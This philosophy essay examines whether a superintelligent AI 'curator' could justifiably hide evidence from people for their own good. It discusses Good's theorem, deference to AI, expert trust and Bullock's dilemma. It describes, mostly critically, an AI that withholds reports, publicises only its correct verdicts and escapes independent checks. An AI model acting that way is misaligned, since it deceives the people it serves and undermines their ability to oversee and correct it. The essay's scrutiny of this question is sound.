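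In an example of the first problem, an imaginary reader called Jenny believes whatever she reads, whether it is history or fantasy. Her parents therefore remove the fantasy books and leave the history books, and her beliefs improve because she has less to misjudge. But a careful reader can also go wrong. Aird mentions the American database where anyone may report health problems that follow vaccination. The number of reports can look alarming, although the proportion of vaccinated people who had problems is extremely low. Someone who had heard only that thousands of reports existed, and not how they were collected, could become more doubtful about the vaccine without reasoning badly.

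A numerical example shows the difference between the two problems. Suppose a treatment is safe, and a reader assigns a probability of 0.8 to its being safe. A hospital then truthfully reports that patients who received the treatment died more often than patients who didn't. Such a report is three times as likely if the treatment is unsafe (a probability of 0.6) as if it is safe (0.2).

A reader who reasons correctly uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Her odds in favour of safety start at 4 to 1. The report is three times as likely if the treatment is unsafe, so her odds fall to 4 to 3, a probability of about 0.57. A second reader overreacts by squaring that factor to nine, so her odds become 4 to 9 and her probability falls to 0.31. A third reader never hears of the report and stays at 0.8.

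Squared error is a common way to score these beliefs. If the treatment is safe, each reader's error is the square of the difference between 1 and the probability she gives to its safety. The reader who never hears of the report has the least evidence but also the smallest error, 0.04, compared with 0.18 for the correct reasoner and 0.48 for the one who overreacts.

The reasoner drew the correct inference from a true report but became less accurate because the evidence happened to point the wrong way.

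### Good's theorem

Although this can happen even to a perfect reasoner, the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 why people should still want more evidence. Suppose someone must choose between several actions, and can either choose now or first learn the answer to some question without giving anything up. Good proved that, by her own probabilities, choosing after she learns the answer is always at least as good, and is better if the answer might change her choice. Graves notes in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) that L. J. Savage also proved a result of this kind, and that both proofs assume she learns the answer for certain and revises her probabilities by the standard rule. Graves extends the result to uncertain evidence.

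The idea of the proof is that someone who waits for the answer can pick the best action for each possible answer, while someone who chooses now has to pick one action to cover them all. The person who waits could always ignore the answer and do what she would have done anyway, so by her own estimate she can't expect to lose by waiting.

The conclusion can fail when the proof's assumptions don't hold. Schwarz calls the general conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* and examines what the proof assumes. For example, the evidence must be free, and looking at it must not change the facts on which success depends. A negotiator might do better not to know her employer's highest offer if the other side would notice that she knew. But exceptions like this don't support hiding an ordinary medical report, and philosophers still rely on the proof. Schurz (2024) uses it in *The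 Principle of Total Evidence* to justify the principle that people should base their degrees of belief on all their evidence.

Good's theorem is about decisions, but a similar result holds for accuracy. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a person expects the smallest error from the probability she actually holds. So a correct reasoner also expects free evidence to make her more accurate. Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, connects decisions and accuracy by arguing that a practically rational person will measure the expected loss from her degrees of belief with a strictly proper rule.

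In the hospital example, the reader doesn't know before publication whether the hospital will report extra deaths. Her probability will fall to 0.57 if it does and rise to 0.89 if it reports none. The table gives the average squared error for someone who learns nothing, someone who weighs either result correctly, and someone who squares the strength of either result. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the reader's starting probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

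| Reader | If the treatment is safe | If it is unsafe | Expected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.160 |
| Weighs the result correctly | 0.047 | 0.512 | 0.140 |
| Overweights the result | 0.099 | 0.411 | 0.161 |

Evidence reduces the correct reasoner's expected error from 0.160 to 0.140, as the theorem predicts. It slightly raises the expected error of the reader who overreacts, to 0.161, so she would do better without the evidence.

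This happens only if her overreaction is quite severe. Someone who treated the alarming report as about five times as likely if the treatment is unsafe as if it is safe, and exaggerated a reassuring one to match, would still benefit from the evidence, with an expected error of 0.146. Even the reader who squares the strength of an alarming report would benefit a little, with an error of 0.159, if she treated a reassuring result correctly. These figures depend on the example, but they show that bias is a reason to withhold evidence only if it is large enough to cancel the evidence's value. American judges make a similar comparison under Rule 403.

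### A filter that knows the answer

The table also shows why a curator differs from a judge. If the treatment is safe, evidence makes the correct reasoner slightly less accurate on average, because she already leaned toward the right answer and the hospital may report extra deaths. If the treatment is unsafe, evidence helps her a lot. She wants the evidence because she doesn't know whether the treatment is safe.

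Like the jurors, a judge doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty, so he can't pick out the evidence that happens to mislead. He can only exclude kinds of evidence that jurors tend to misjudge. If he thought they would weigh a past conviction correctly, and he agreed with them about the probabilities, he would have to expect that excluding it would make them less accurate. So the epistemic case for exclusion by a judge rests on the assumption that jurors would weigh the evidence badly.

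The curator can make a person's belief more accurate without supposing that she is biased, overconfident or bad at statistics. Suppose it knows that the treatment is safe. It can then hide the hospital's report of extra deaths just because the report is misleading, though it would publish the same kind of report about a dangerous treatment. A correct reasoner's credence that the treatment is safe then stays at 0.8 instead of falling to 0.57, at least if she draws no conclusion from the silence.

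So filtering makes sense for anyone who knows less than the curator, which weakens the objection that it makes sense only for people who reason poorly. Goldman's comparison with parents who keep dangerous toys from children doesn't fit this case, because the danger of the toys comes from children misusing them, while the hospital's report would mislead an adult who used it correctly.

But the curator could also have told the reader more. Suppose the hospital had given the treatment mainly to patients who were already very ill. Those patients would have died more often than the others whether or not the treatment was safe. Once the reader knows this, the extra deaths are no longer evidence of danger, and if she reasons correctly she returns to 0.8, where she would have been if she had never heard of the report. The reader who squares the strength of evidence also returns to 0.8 if she takes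 the explanation into account, because a report that is equally likely whether or not the treatment is safe has a strength of one, and one squared is one.

So the curator can achieve the same accuracy by hiding the report or by publishing it with the explanation. To justify hiding it, the curator needs a reason beyond the report being misleading, because the report stops misleading people once they know why it came out as it did. The explanation might take hours to follow, or involve other patients' private records. Readers might also remember the deaths and forget the explanation, which experiments could test. Only some of these reasons depend on a low opinion of the reader.

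Explanations of this kind won't always exist, because some results are bad luck. A small trial, for example, might happen to include several patients who would have died anyway. The curator can then offer other evidence, such as larger trials, or state its conclusion.

### Deferring to a superintelligence

If the curator knows better than its readers, perhaps the readers should believe what it tells them. Nick Bostrom proposed the principle of epistemic deference in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, while discussing how people should choose the values of a superintelligent system. Our understanding of what is good may be deeply flawed, so we could leave part of the thinking to a system that is better at it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry, *Principle of epistemic deference*, calls it a heuristic, a rule of thumb that may have exceptions.

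Deference would work very well in the hospital example. Suppose the curator says that the treatment is safe, and the reader knows that its verdicts on such questions are right 99% of the time, whatever a particular hospital has reported. If she has seen the report and weighed it correctly, the verdict raises her confidence that the treatment is safe from 0.57 to about 0.99. Even the reader who overreacted to the report would rise from 0.31 to about 0.98 if she gave the verdict its proper weight. Both would be far more accurate than a reader who saw neither the report nor the verdict and stayed at 0.8. For readers who trust the curator, hiding the report as well would make almost no difference.

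The principle therefore supports advice much more clearly than it supports filtering. It concerns how people should respond to a superintelligence's opinion, and they can't respond to an opinion they never hear. People could defer to the curator's opinion about what to read, as a defender of filtering might propose, only if the curator told them that the hospital report existed and advised them not to read it. Those who took that advice would have consented to the omission, so it would no longer be paternalistic.

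*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses a stronger view of deference, on which the output of an AI system reliable enough to count as an "Artificial Epistemic Authority" should replace the user's own reasons instead of being added to them. If that view were correct, the reader should ignore the hospital's report once she had the curator's verdict. But she could do so with the report in front of her, so the view doesn't justify withholding it, just as a doctor may not remove the medical books from a patient's house because she ought to trust his diagnosis over her own reading.

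The overconfidence that Ahlstrom-Vij describes could connect deference to filtering. If people override good formulas, they will probably override a superintelligence too. A reader may think she has spotted a broken leg, some fact about the hospital that the curator has missed, and keep her probability at 0.31. Advice would then fail for the same reason that other voluntary help fails, and the curator could get her closer to the truth by withholding the report. This is probably the best case for filtering over advice, but it again depends on people being bad at judging when to trust themselves.

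Some readers would have a better reason not to defer. The curator's verdicts are 99% reliable by assumption, but readers may not know that, and someone who has never been able to check them against an independent source shouldn't take it for granted. She might reasonably give the verdicts little weight and stay close to 0.57. Hiding the report would still make her belief more accurate, and the curator could do it without thinking she had made a mistake. But it would bypass her justified doubt, which it could have tried to answer by letting others test its record.

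## What a curator would have to know

John Stuart Mill objected to paternalism partly because paternalists know too little. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that people differ widely in their tastes, characters and circumstances, so an official who interferes with their lives for their own good will often get it wrong. This objection should weaken as the paternalist learns more. Hrishikesh Joshi and Robert Simpson have each applied a version of it to inquiry, and a superintelligence seems well placed to answer both versions.

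### Spillovers

Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, describes a murder mystery. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green. Wadsworth's fingerprints are on the weapon, he has no alibi, and he had a motive, since Green was about to report his insurance fraud to the police. But somebody saw Scarlett leave the mansion that evening, and she and Green had been through a bitter divorce.

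Mustard wants to convince Peacock that Wadsworth is the murderer. Peacock already knows about the divorce, and Mustard expects her to make too much of it. He therefore tells her about the fingerprints, the motive and the missing alibi, but not that somebody saw Scarlett. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it.

However, Peacock knows two things that Mustard doesn't: Scarlett works for an insurance company and has gambling debts due soon. These facts prove little alone, but together with the sighting and the timing of Green's death, they strongly suggest that Scarlett was in on the fraud. Peacock would have worked this out if Mustard had told her everything. By withholding information, he led her to a true belief about the murder but kept her from forming one about the fraud. Joshi calls this kind of unintended effect an epistemic spillover.

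Whether Peacock is better off depends on how badly she would have misjudged the full evidence. If she would have blamed Scarlett for the murder, Mustard has saved her from a serious mistake, and one has to decide whether the murder matters more than the fraud. If she would only have become less sure about Wadsworth, Mustard has probably left her worse off.

Hiding the hospital's report of extra deaths could also have a spillover. Suppose one reader's father is about to receive the treatment. Without the report, she may not learn that the hospital gives it mainly to patients who are already very ill, and so may not realise how ill he is.

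Spillovers can also be good, since hiding a fact might prevent a mistake about something else. Joshi expects most of them to be bad, because people are usually good at judging what evidence supports, as when they see wet streets and infer that it has rained. This fits Good's theorem, which implies that someone who weighs free evidence correctly can expect to gain from it. A defender of filtering may think that people misjudge vaccines, but he would have to think they misjudge most other things too in order to expect spillovers to help.

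To avoid bad spillovers, a paternalist needs expertise in every subject that the withheld evidence bears on. He also has to know the person's total evidence on the question, including background beliefs that change what a new fact supports. Human experts rarely meet either requirement.

Expertise is usually narrow, but evidence about one subject often bears on others. Joshi calls this the problem of containment. Suppose a climate scientist wins over a conservative sceptic by talking about green jobs and new exports. She accepts that people are causing climate change, but she also comes to believe, falsely, that dealing with it will cost almost nothing. To foresee this, the scientist would have to know economics. He must either risk causing such false beliefs or make judgements outside his field, where even distinguished experts can go wrong. Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry,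 went on to claim that large doses of vitamin C could cure cancer. People with broader ambitions do not do much better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts on geopolitics predicted events no better than laypeople did.

Paternalists are also often wrong about what other people think. Joshi cites studies in which political partisans overestimated how extreme their opponents were. The people who worked hardest to persuade others were especially likely to make this mistake.

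A superintelligence would largely solve the problem of containment, because it would be an expert in both economics and climate science. It would also know far more about Peacock's evidence than Mustard did, because it would have supplied most of what she reads, and it could check combinations of facts that no human would have time for. If Peacock has 1,000 beliefs about the people in the case, the sighting could combine with any of 499,500 pairs of them. But she may have heard about the gambling debts from a friend over dinner, and the curator would have to listen in or ask her to find that out.

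Even a curator who knew all of everyone's evidence would have trouble stopping people from sharing it. The curator might show the sighting to Peacock, who would learn something from it, and hide it from her neighbours, who would wrongly blame Scarlett for the murder if they heard about it. But Peacock would probably tell them. To prevent this, the curator would have to control what people say to one another as well as what they read.

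### Interests and temperament

Simpson thinks a paternalist also has to know what people want to find out. Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij both accept that a true belief benefits someone only to the extent that she is interested in the question. Simpson's example of a truth that benefits hardly anyone is that 60,817 people watched the Melbourne Demons beat the Adelaide Crows in 1998.

A person's interests often change as she learns. The visitor who hid the unreliable book in Simpson's library case thought he knew what the novice wanted to read about. But she might start with the Vietnam War and go on to read about the battles her father fought in, war photography, or French colonial architecture, and the hidden book might have been a good introduction to one of these. He could have learned more about her interests by asking her.

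People also differ in whether they need new facts or time to think about the facts they have. Simpson draws on the philosopher Jane Friedman, who points out that learning new facts and thinking about old ones compete for the same limited time and attention. A chess student may be ready to learn new openings one day and get more out of familiar puzzles the next, and she can sometimes tell which she needs better than her coach can. Someone who controls information affects this balance even if he never thinks about it, because showing a person a fact encourages her to start inquiring, and taking one away encourages her to stop.

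Some subjects may deserve everyone's attention, whatever their interests. Simpson answers that even if everyone ought to learn something about Covid-19, this doesn't settle how much time they should spend on it rather than on everything else.

He concludes that consulting people generally helps them more than controlling what they see. But he concedes in a footnote that, in at least some cases, one could presumably learn someone's interests and temperament without consulting her. He also admits that nobody can go through online users one by one to find out what each needs.

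A superintelligence could both infer what people need and ask them. It might notice from the way a woman reads that she is tired, and save a difficult article for the morning. That weakens Simpson's argument, since the curator could get much of the benefit of consultation without consulting. But it could just as easily ask her. A system that already talks to a million people every day can't claim, as a health department could, that it is unable to interview them all, so it would need a positive reason not to ask. Simpson accepts that consultation might sometimes derail a person's learning, for example by feeding an appetite for misleading information, but he considers such cases unusual.

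### What the curator could still get wrong

Interests that a person hasn't formed yet are a harder problem, because the curator helps to form them. Suppose it predicts that the library novice will become absorbed in war photography if she finds the book and in diplomacy if she doesn't, and that she will be glad either way. Even if both predictions are accurate, the curator can't use them to decide which interest to give her. Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij also count the interests people would have if fully informed and reflective. But as Simpson notes, equally informed and reflective people would still be interested in different things. The curator can leave the book on the shelf and let her choose, but then it isn't filtering.

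Undiscovered evidence is another problem. In *The Censor's Burden*, Joshi imagines a censor who reasons well and has no biases but, like the curator, can still be wrong. Joshi argues that even knowing something to be true doesn't justify blocking future evidence against it. If I know I am meeting a friend at a restaurant tonight, I am right to drive there, but I should keep checking my messages. People sometimes think they know things they don't, and they find out from later evidence.

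Any justification a censor starts with also weakens over time. If censors had banned criticism of Newton's physics in 1859, physicists would have had little reason to look for its flaws and no way to publish any they found. We might never have had Einstein's general theory of relativity. Joshi argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* that when people are pressured not to share evidence for one side of a question, that is a reason to doubt the other side, because the evidence people have is then probably lopsided.

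Part of this argument doesn't apply to the curator. It filters only what reaches the public, so it would see an objection to Newton even if nobody else did. It could also run its own experiments. But some observations have to come from people. When a hospital reports unexpected deaths, doctors elsewhere may check their records, and patients may mention symptoms they would otherwise have ignored. If the curator hides the report from everyone, none of this happens. Sending the report only to doctors would recover much of the evidence, though not what the patients would have noticed.

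The curator also filters evidence on many questions. If there are 10,000 and it is right about 99% of them, it will be wrong about 100. On those, the evidence it hides as misleading may be what people would need to discover its mistake.

Finally, a curator may be responsible for the harm that an omission causes. Joshi supposes that Peacock doesn't know about Scarlett's part in the fraud and so can't tell the police, who get an innocent Mrs White convicted. Mustard seems at least partly responsible. The true belief he gave Peacock doesn't excuse him, just as painting a beautiful mural doesn't excuse an artist for polluting a lake with the paint.

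Better knowledge would make such disasters rarer but harder to excuse. Mustard could say he had never heard of the gambling debts, but a curator that knew about them and withheld the sighting anyway would not have that excuse. Publishing evidence can also do foreseeable harm. Some readers of the hospital's report might refuse a safe treatment and die, and it isn't obvious that the curator would be less responsible for those deaths than for harm caused by withholding evidence. One difference is that these readers would have made the decision themselves, with the report in front of them.

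### What makes someone fit to interfere

Even if the curator knows everything it needs to know, its readers still have to find that out. Croce quotes Goldman's 1991 requirement that to justify any particular case of epistemic paternalism "we must have grounds for taking the agent to be an expert".

Croce thinks expertise is the wrong thing to look for. In one of his cases, a famous mathematician advises her student to work on a problem as if nobody had solved it, so that he will understand it fully. A week later, she forgets her advice and tells him the solution. She is an expert and means to help, but she shouldn't have interfered.

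In another case, Emma and Frank are hiring staff. Emma has noticed that Frank is biased against women, so she gives him anonymized CVs. She has no more expertise in recruitment than he does, but she understands what he needs. Croce thinks she would be wrong to do this if Frank were already suspicious of his colleagues and the trick would destroy his trust in her.

Croce therefore separates the abilities that make a good researcher, such as creativity and intellectual courage, from "novice-oriented" abilities, such as empathy and sensitivity to what someone else needs. A justified paternalist must have the novice-oriented abilities and be better placed than the other person on the matter at hand. The disagreement is partly verbal, since Grundmann's *Experts* reports that Goldman later defined an expert as someone with the capacity to help laypeople, which is much closer to Croce's requirement.

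On either definition, people need reason to believe both that the curator is right about the vaccine and that it is a good judge of what they should see. Proving theorems that had defeated every human mathematician would show that it was brilliant, but would not by itself give them reason to believe either.

### Evidence from the curator about the curator

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence laypeople can use to decide which of two experts to trust: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The curator would control most of what people learn about all five.

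The agreement of other experts is evidence only if those experts are at least partly independent. Suppose someone has no idea whether a treatment is safe, and asks a doctor who would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 10% of the time if it weren't. If the doctor calls it safe, the odds of safety rise from even to 9 to 1. If a second doctor, equally reliable and fully independent, agrees, the odds rise to 81 to 1. But if the second doctor is as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the odds stay at 9 to 1. Goldman compares such experts to the slavish followers of a guru. If doctors learned nearly all their medicine from the curator, the agreement of a thousand of them could add almost nothing to the curator's own word. Their credentials would also add little if their examiners had learned from the curator.

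Goldman also suggests that a layperson can sometimes tell who is winning an argument by noticing whose objections go unanswered. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that a well-prepared debater will outshine an expert every time, unless the expert is a skilled debater too. A superintelligence could presumably argue either side well enough to win. Showing its reasoning wouldn't necessarily help, since *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible step-by-step reasoning encourages people to see an AI system as a superior thinker and defer to it. The paper considers it legitimate to treat a system as an authority on a task when users understand well enough what it can and can't do.

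Evidence of bias is often easier to use. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Readers who know who paid for a study can allow for the sponsor's possible influence. The curator is benevolent by assumption, but its readers can't assume that, and a selfish curator would also call itself benevolent.

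Keith Harris's *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) discusses situations in which one party can control another's evidence but not the other way round. Parents and teachers often use this power well, and a party can have it without using it. But Harris says that where only one party has this power, it may be expected to promote evidence favourable to itself and suppress the rest. A curator that answered 800 out of 1,000 questions correctly could publicise only those 800 and appear never to have made a mistake. Good and bad curators could both publish a perfect record, so the record would do little to tell them apart.

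Goldman is most hopeful about track records that people can check for themselves. In 2000, few people could tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who keeps making correct predictions of this kind must know something that other people don't. Ordinary people can also see whether a mechanic's repair gets their car going again, and the curator can't filter either of these observations.

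The curator's verdict on a vaccine is much harder to check than its eclipse predictions. If a side effect affects one person in 100,000, hardly anyone will notice it among the people they know, and the statistics that would reveal it reach the public through the curator. Judging the filter is harder still, because people would have to know what they would have believed if they had seen what it removed. A perfect record on eclipses is some evidence of the curator's general ability, but not of its ability to filter information well.

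Levy doubts that criteria like Goldman's can create well-founded trust where there was none. Using the criteria independently takes expertise, for instance to judge whether scientists in a field rely on one another too much. In practice, he thinks, people use them to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. A woman who trusts her local university could reasonably extend that trust to a curator the university had tested. But if everything she knows about the university comes from that curator, her trust in the university can't support her trust in the curator.

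Current work on deference to AI runs into the same difficulty. Lange rejects the view that an AI authority's verdict should replace people's own reasons, and proposes that they defer by default but hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
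- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

This is sensible advice for someone with several sources of information. But under a curator, she might never hear of errors or of a rival's disagreement. She could follow Lange's rule perfectly and still defer almost every time, because only her own observations could give her a reason not to. Lange warns that people in an environment curated by AI may find it nearly impossible to recognise when that environment has become corrupt.

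Widespread deference to AI does not show that people have good grounds for it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a study in which users in India often treated AI judgements as correct whatever the stakes. It also cites an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. That result might not hold for a superintelligence, since scrutiny helps only when people can catch the AI's mistakes.

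An independent audit would provide better grounds. Suppose a panel that the curator doesn't control picks 300 withheld items at random and finds that the curator was right to withhold every one. The panel could then be about 95% confident that the curator was wrong to withhold no more than 1% of all the withheld items. But the panel has to be able to tell whether each item was misleading, and human auditors may be unable to do so on the questions where a superintelligence has the greatest advantage. Time would settle some of these questions, as it will settle the one about the eclipse, so the panel could keep the withheld items and look at them again in ten years. Until then, its confidence in the curator on the hardest questions would rest on how well the curator had done on easier ones.

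## Which epistemic goods filtering serves

An audit like this could show how often the curator had kept people from a false belief, but not whether it had made them better knowers, because people disagree about what that involves. Joshi mentions knowledge, true belief and understanding, and notes that people may weigh them differently. A curator that filters for the whole public has to pick one weighting for everybody.

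### True belief and understanding

Pritchard uses a familiar comparison to explain why a veritist ultimately cares only about truth. People want a reliable coffee machine because they want good coffee, but if two cups are identical, nobody prefers the one from the more reliable machine. If truth is like the coffee, a true belief that someone can defend is epistemically no better than the same belief held by someone who has never heard the objections.

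Pritchard is willing to grant this, but veritism is a claim only about epistemic value. Understanding might add nothing to true belief epistemically and still be an important part of a good life. His argument starts from achievements, which are successes that come from a person's own ability. Some are trivial, like raising an arm, but others take a lot of skill or overcome a serious obstacle, and a life without any of these would be poorer, even if luck gave the person everything she wanted. Pritchard thinks understanding always involves an achievement of this stronger kind, while knowledge often doesn't. If a parent tells a small child that faulty wiring burned their house down, the child knows the cause but won't understand it until he grasps how wiring can start a fire.

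Understanding probably doesn't always take special skill, since most people understand why a dropped glass broke. But it takes skill to understand why a hospital's report of extra deaths doesn't show that a treatment is dangerous, and the curator's filter affects this sort of understanding.

Pritchard concludes that paternalists should promote understanding as well as true belief, and recognizes that the two can conflict. Hiding evidence that would make a person doubt a truth may protect her belief but remove a crucial step towards understanding. He later defended veritism as an account of epistemic value, as the textbook chapter *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue* notes. *Pritchard's Case for Veritism* replies that a good inquirer may love understanding and wisdom, as well as truth, for their own sake. The curator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because if understanding has extra value,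 whether epistemic or ethical, losing it is a reason against hiding evidence.

In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill held that unless people discuss a true opinion fully and often, it becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They forget the reasons for it and then much of its meaning, until they repeat the words without acting on them. One of his examples was Christians who professed the teachings of the New Testament but took their standards of conduct from the customs of their class or nation.

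Mill also thought it was not enough for a teacher to summarise the objections. He thought people should hear them from someone who believes them and argues for them in earnest. He complained that the Catholic Church let its clergy study its opponents' books in order to answer them, while laypeople had to take its doctrines on trust. Everyone but the curator would be in the laypeople's position, because only the curator would read the opponents.

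Suppose Helen and Paul each have opinions on 100 medical questions. The curator has hidden every serious objection from Helen, and she is right about 95 of the questions. Paul has read the objections, some of which misled him, and he is right about 85. But he can explain each of those 85 beliefs and answer the usual objection to it.

A veritist who only counts correct answers will rank Helen higher, and a friend who wanted a quick answer would do better to ask her. Someone who shares Pritchard's view has to decide how much truth to give up for understanding, and could reasonably prefer Paul. Mill would clearly prefer Paul, and would doubt that Helen fully grasps the 95 truths she repeats.

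The veritist can reply that the count leaves out 170 truths, because for each of his 85 correct beliefs, Paul also knows an objection and why it fails. Pritchard notes that veritists don't have to maximize the number of true beliefs anyway, and they could hold that truths which explain many others matter more.

They can also say that Paul's beliefs are more likely to last. Suppose that each year Helen gives up 2% of her true beliefs because she meets objections that the curator missed and can't answer them. After six years she will have about 84 left (95 × 0.98⁶), one fewer than Paul if he keeps all of his. So a veritist can value understanding as a way of keeping true beliefs, and accept much of what Mill says about dead dogma.

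This last reply works only if some objections get through the filter. The better the curator is at keeping objections out, the less Helen needs to be able to answer them, and with a perfect filter she would keep all 95 beliefs for life. She would still seem to be missing something, so understanding matters for more than keeping one's beliefs true.

Nobody can be like Paul about everything, though. Most people take most of medicine on trust and don't want to study clinical trials. But as things stand, Helen could decide to study one subject properly, perhaps because her son is ill, and she would find the objections. If the curator hides them, she can't become like Paul even on the one question she cares about.

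### Bullock's dilemma

Veritists, Pritchard and Mill all assume that it is good to make someone a better knower. Bullock asks why this would be good enough to justify interfering with her, and presents a dilemma:

1. Epistemic paternalists have to explain why it is valuable to make someone epistemically better off.
2. It is valuable either because it contributes to her wellbeing or independently of her wellbeing.
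3. If it is valuable because of her wellbeing, then epistemic paternalism is just a part of ordinary paternalism, and paternalists must accept that they may sometimes make her beliefs worse in order to make her life better.
4. If it is valuable independently, its value seems too slight to outweigh her claim to decide whether others may interfere with her.
5. So either epistemic paternalism isn't morally distinctive, or it is implausible that it is ever justified.

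Bullock supports the third premise with cases in which ignorance or error seems to benefit people. US officials have lied about drugs, for instance by suggesting that marijuana turns people into "crazed killers". There is some reason to think those lies did more harm than good, but if they had kept people off drugs and improved their lives, a paternalist who cared only about wellbeing couldn't object that they were false. A patient may feel better after taking a sugar pill, though Bullock says this works only if her doctor deceives her about it. Telling patients about a drug's side effects can cause those effects. There is also evidence that people who think too well of themselves are less prone to depression and more likely to succeed.

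A curator that valued true beliefs only as a means to wellbeing would therefore have to hide accurate warnings from some patients and tell a nervous pianist that she plays better than she does. Bullock thinks it would be arbitrary for such a curator to interfere only when this improved people's beliefs. It would be like a "dental health" paternalist who interfered with people to protect their teeth but never to improve their sleep.

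There could be reasons to confine the curator to improving beliefs, even if the ultimate point is to improve lives. A dentist treats only teeth, although other things matter too, and people have good reasons not to let their dentist manage the rest of their lives.

One such reason is that a curator that sometimes lies for people's own good is less useful to them when it tells the truth. Suppose it praises every good novel, and also half of the bad ones to keep their authors happy. A writer who knows this, and thinks one new novel in five is good, should be only one-third confident that hers is good after the curator praises it. If the curator praised only good novels, she could be certain. Bullock considers the reply that a placebo is harmless because it deceives someone about only one thing, and says the paternalist would have to explain why the extent of a deception matters. The writer's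 case provides part of an explanation. One doctor's sugar pill barely affects what a patient can believe about anything else, but people rely on the curator's word about almost everything.

Being right about one's own life may also be part of living well, and not just a means to it. Suppose a man is happy because he believes his colleagues admire him, but they laugh at him when he leaves the room. Many people would say his life is going worse than he thinks, even if he never finds out. If they are right, flattering the pianist harms the pianist even when it works. That harm doesn't rule out every well-meant lie, but it makes such lies harder to justify.

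Defenders of the curator can therefore accept that its filtering is ordinary paternalism. They need to show that the filtering is justified, not that it belongs to a category of its own.

The other side of the dilemma is harder to escape. Bullock imagines someone who unconsciously learns quantum mechanics from physics lectures played to him while he sleeps. The sleeper has no interest in the subject, and the knowledge makes no difference to his wellbeing. It still seems wrong to play him the lectures, and Bullock thinks the sleeper could fairly complain even if he had wanted to learn quantum mechanics. Jackson agrees.

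Jackson adds that one can ask whether an interference is epistemically justified, meaning that it promotes epistemic goods on balance, without asking whether it is justified all things considered. Goldman's 1991 paper was about epistemic justification. The lectures may well be justified in that sense, since the sleeper ends up knowing more physics. This distinction protects Goldman's question from Bullock's objection, but it doesn't make it permissible to play lectures to a sleeping man through headphones.

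The example combines a severe intrusion with truths of no use to the person who learns them. Jackson remarks that it is much less clear that simply giving somebody a book on quantum mechanics would be wrong. Some truths also matter a great deal to those who learn them. Bullock anticipates this reply and suggests in a note that a paternalist might interfere only when the improvement fits the goals a person would have if she were informed and rational.

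Daphne's case is a better test because the truth she asked not to hear is important. But much of the good that Bullock expects from telling her that her child won't have Tay-Sachs is relief from anxiety. Suppose the genetic result had instead shown that she does carry the trait, and that, because she is already preparing for the disease, the news would only frighten her without changing what she does. She would still gain an important true belief, but far fewer people would want her doctor to override her request. This suggests that telling Daphne seems justified in the original case mostly because it benefits her wellbeing.

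Even if some truths are important enough to justify overriding a person's wishes, this mainly supports telling people things, whereas the curator usually withholds information. A woman whose parents never told her she was adopted has arguably missed something that matters, whether or not the news would have made her happier. But when the curator hides the hospital's report, the reader learns nothing important. She only remains more confident that a treatment is safe, which matters mostly because she might otherwise refuse it, so the value of that confidence again comes from her wellbeing.

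The size of the curator's audience doesn't help justify filtering either. If hiding one report makes a billion people slightly more accurate, it also overrides a billion people's claims to decide for themselves. If a slight gain in accuracy can't outweigh one person's claim, multiplying both by a billion won't change the result.

Bullock's dilemma makes it unlikely that more accurate beliefs alone justify filtering, though it doesn't show that the curator may never filter. The curator would need to show that filtering would make people's lives go better, and then ordinary objections to paternalism would apply.

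### Hiding answers so that people can find them

If understanding is worth more than true belief, the curator might have a reason to withhold the truth. Suppose it has proved a famous conjecture and keeps the proof secret so that human mathematicians can find one themselves. This is epistemic paternalism if the curator does it for the sake of their understanding, and not to protect their careers or enjoyment, even though people initially know less.

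In *Joy in Discovery* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers three explanations for why being the first to solve a major mystery is, by many accounts, an extraordinary high. One is that someone who has struggled with a problem for months gains an understanding that nobody can get just by hearing the answer. Another is that people value whatever they have worked hard for. The third, and least flattering, is that they enjoy beating everyone else.

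Yudkowsky thinks the joy of discovery shouldn't depend on what others know. If the universe is large enough, somebody far away has already answered every question that has an answer, so nobody could ever have a joy that required being first. He concludes that whatever a person doesn't know is still a mystery to her, even if her neighbour understands it. This is a reason against hiding the proof, because a mathematician who wants the joy of finding a proof herself can simply not read the curator's. But Yudkowsky concedes that the satisfaction of telling one's civilization something new comes only once per discovery, and that hoping for it may keep people working on a problem for years.

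On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and that the company was discussing how best to inform mathematicians. OpenAI released the results on 6 October, and The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) put their number at more than 350. For those 15 days, a mathematician could know that OpenAI had solved many problems without knowing whether the problem she was working on was one of them.

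Some of the reactions in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) sound like an argument for secrecy. Nicholas Williams writes that the end of an era in which solving problems set mathematicians apart "feels sad for those of us who like to solve problems". Henry Wilton calls open problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries, and says they provide a yardstick and long-term goals. Henry Bradford worries that bright young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. A curator that hid its proofs would leave the problems open for mathematicians, which would preserve the yardstick and perhaps the incentive to learn.

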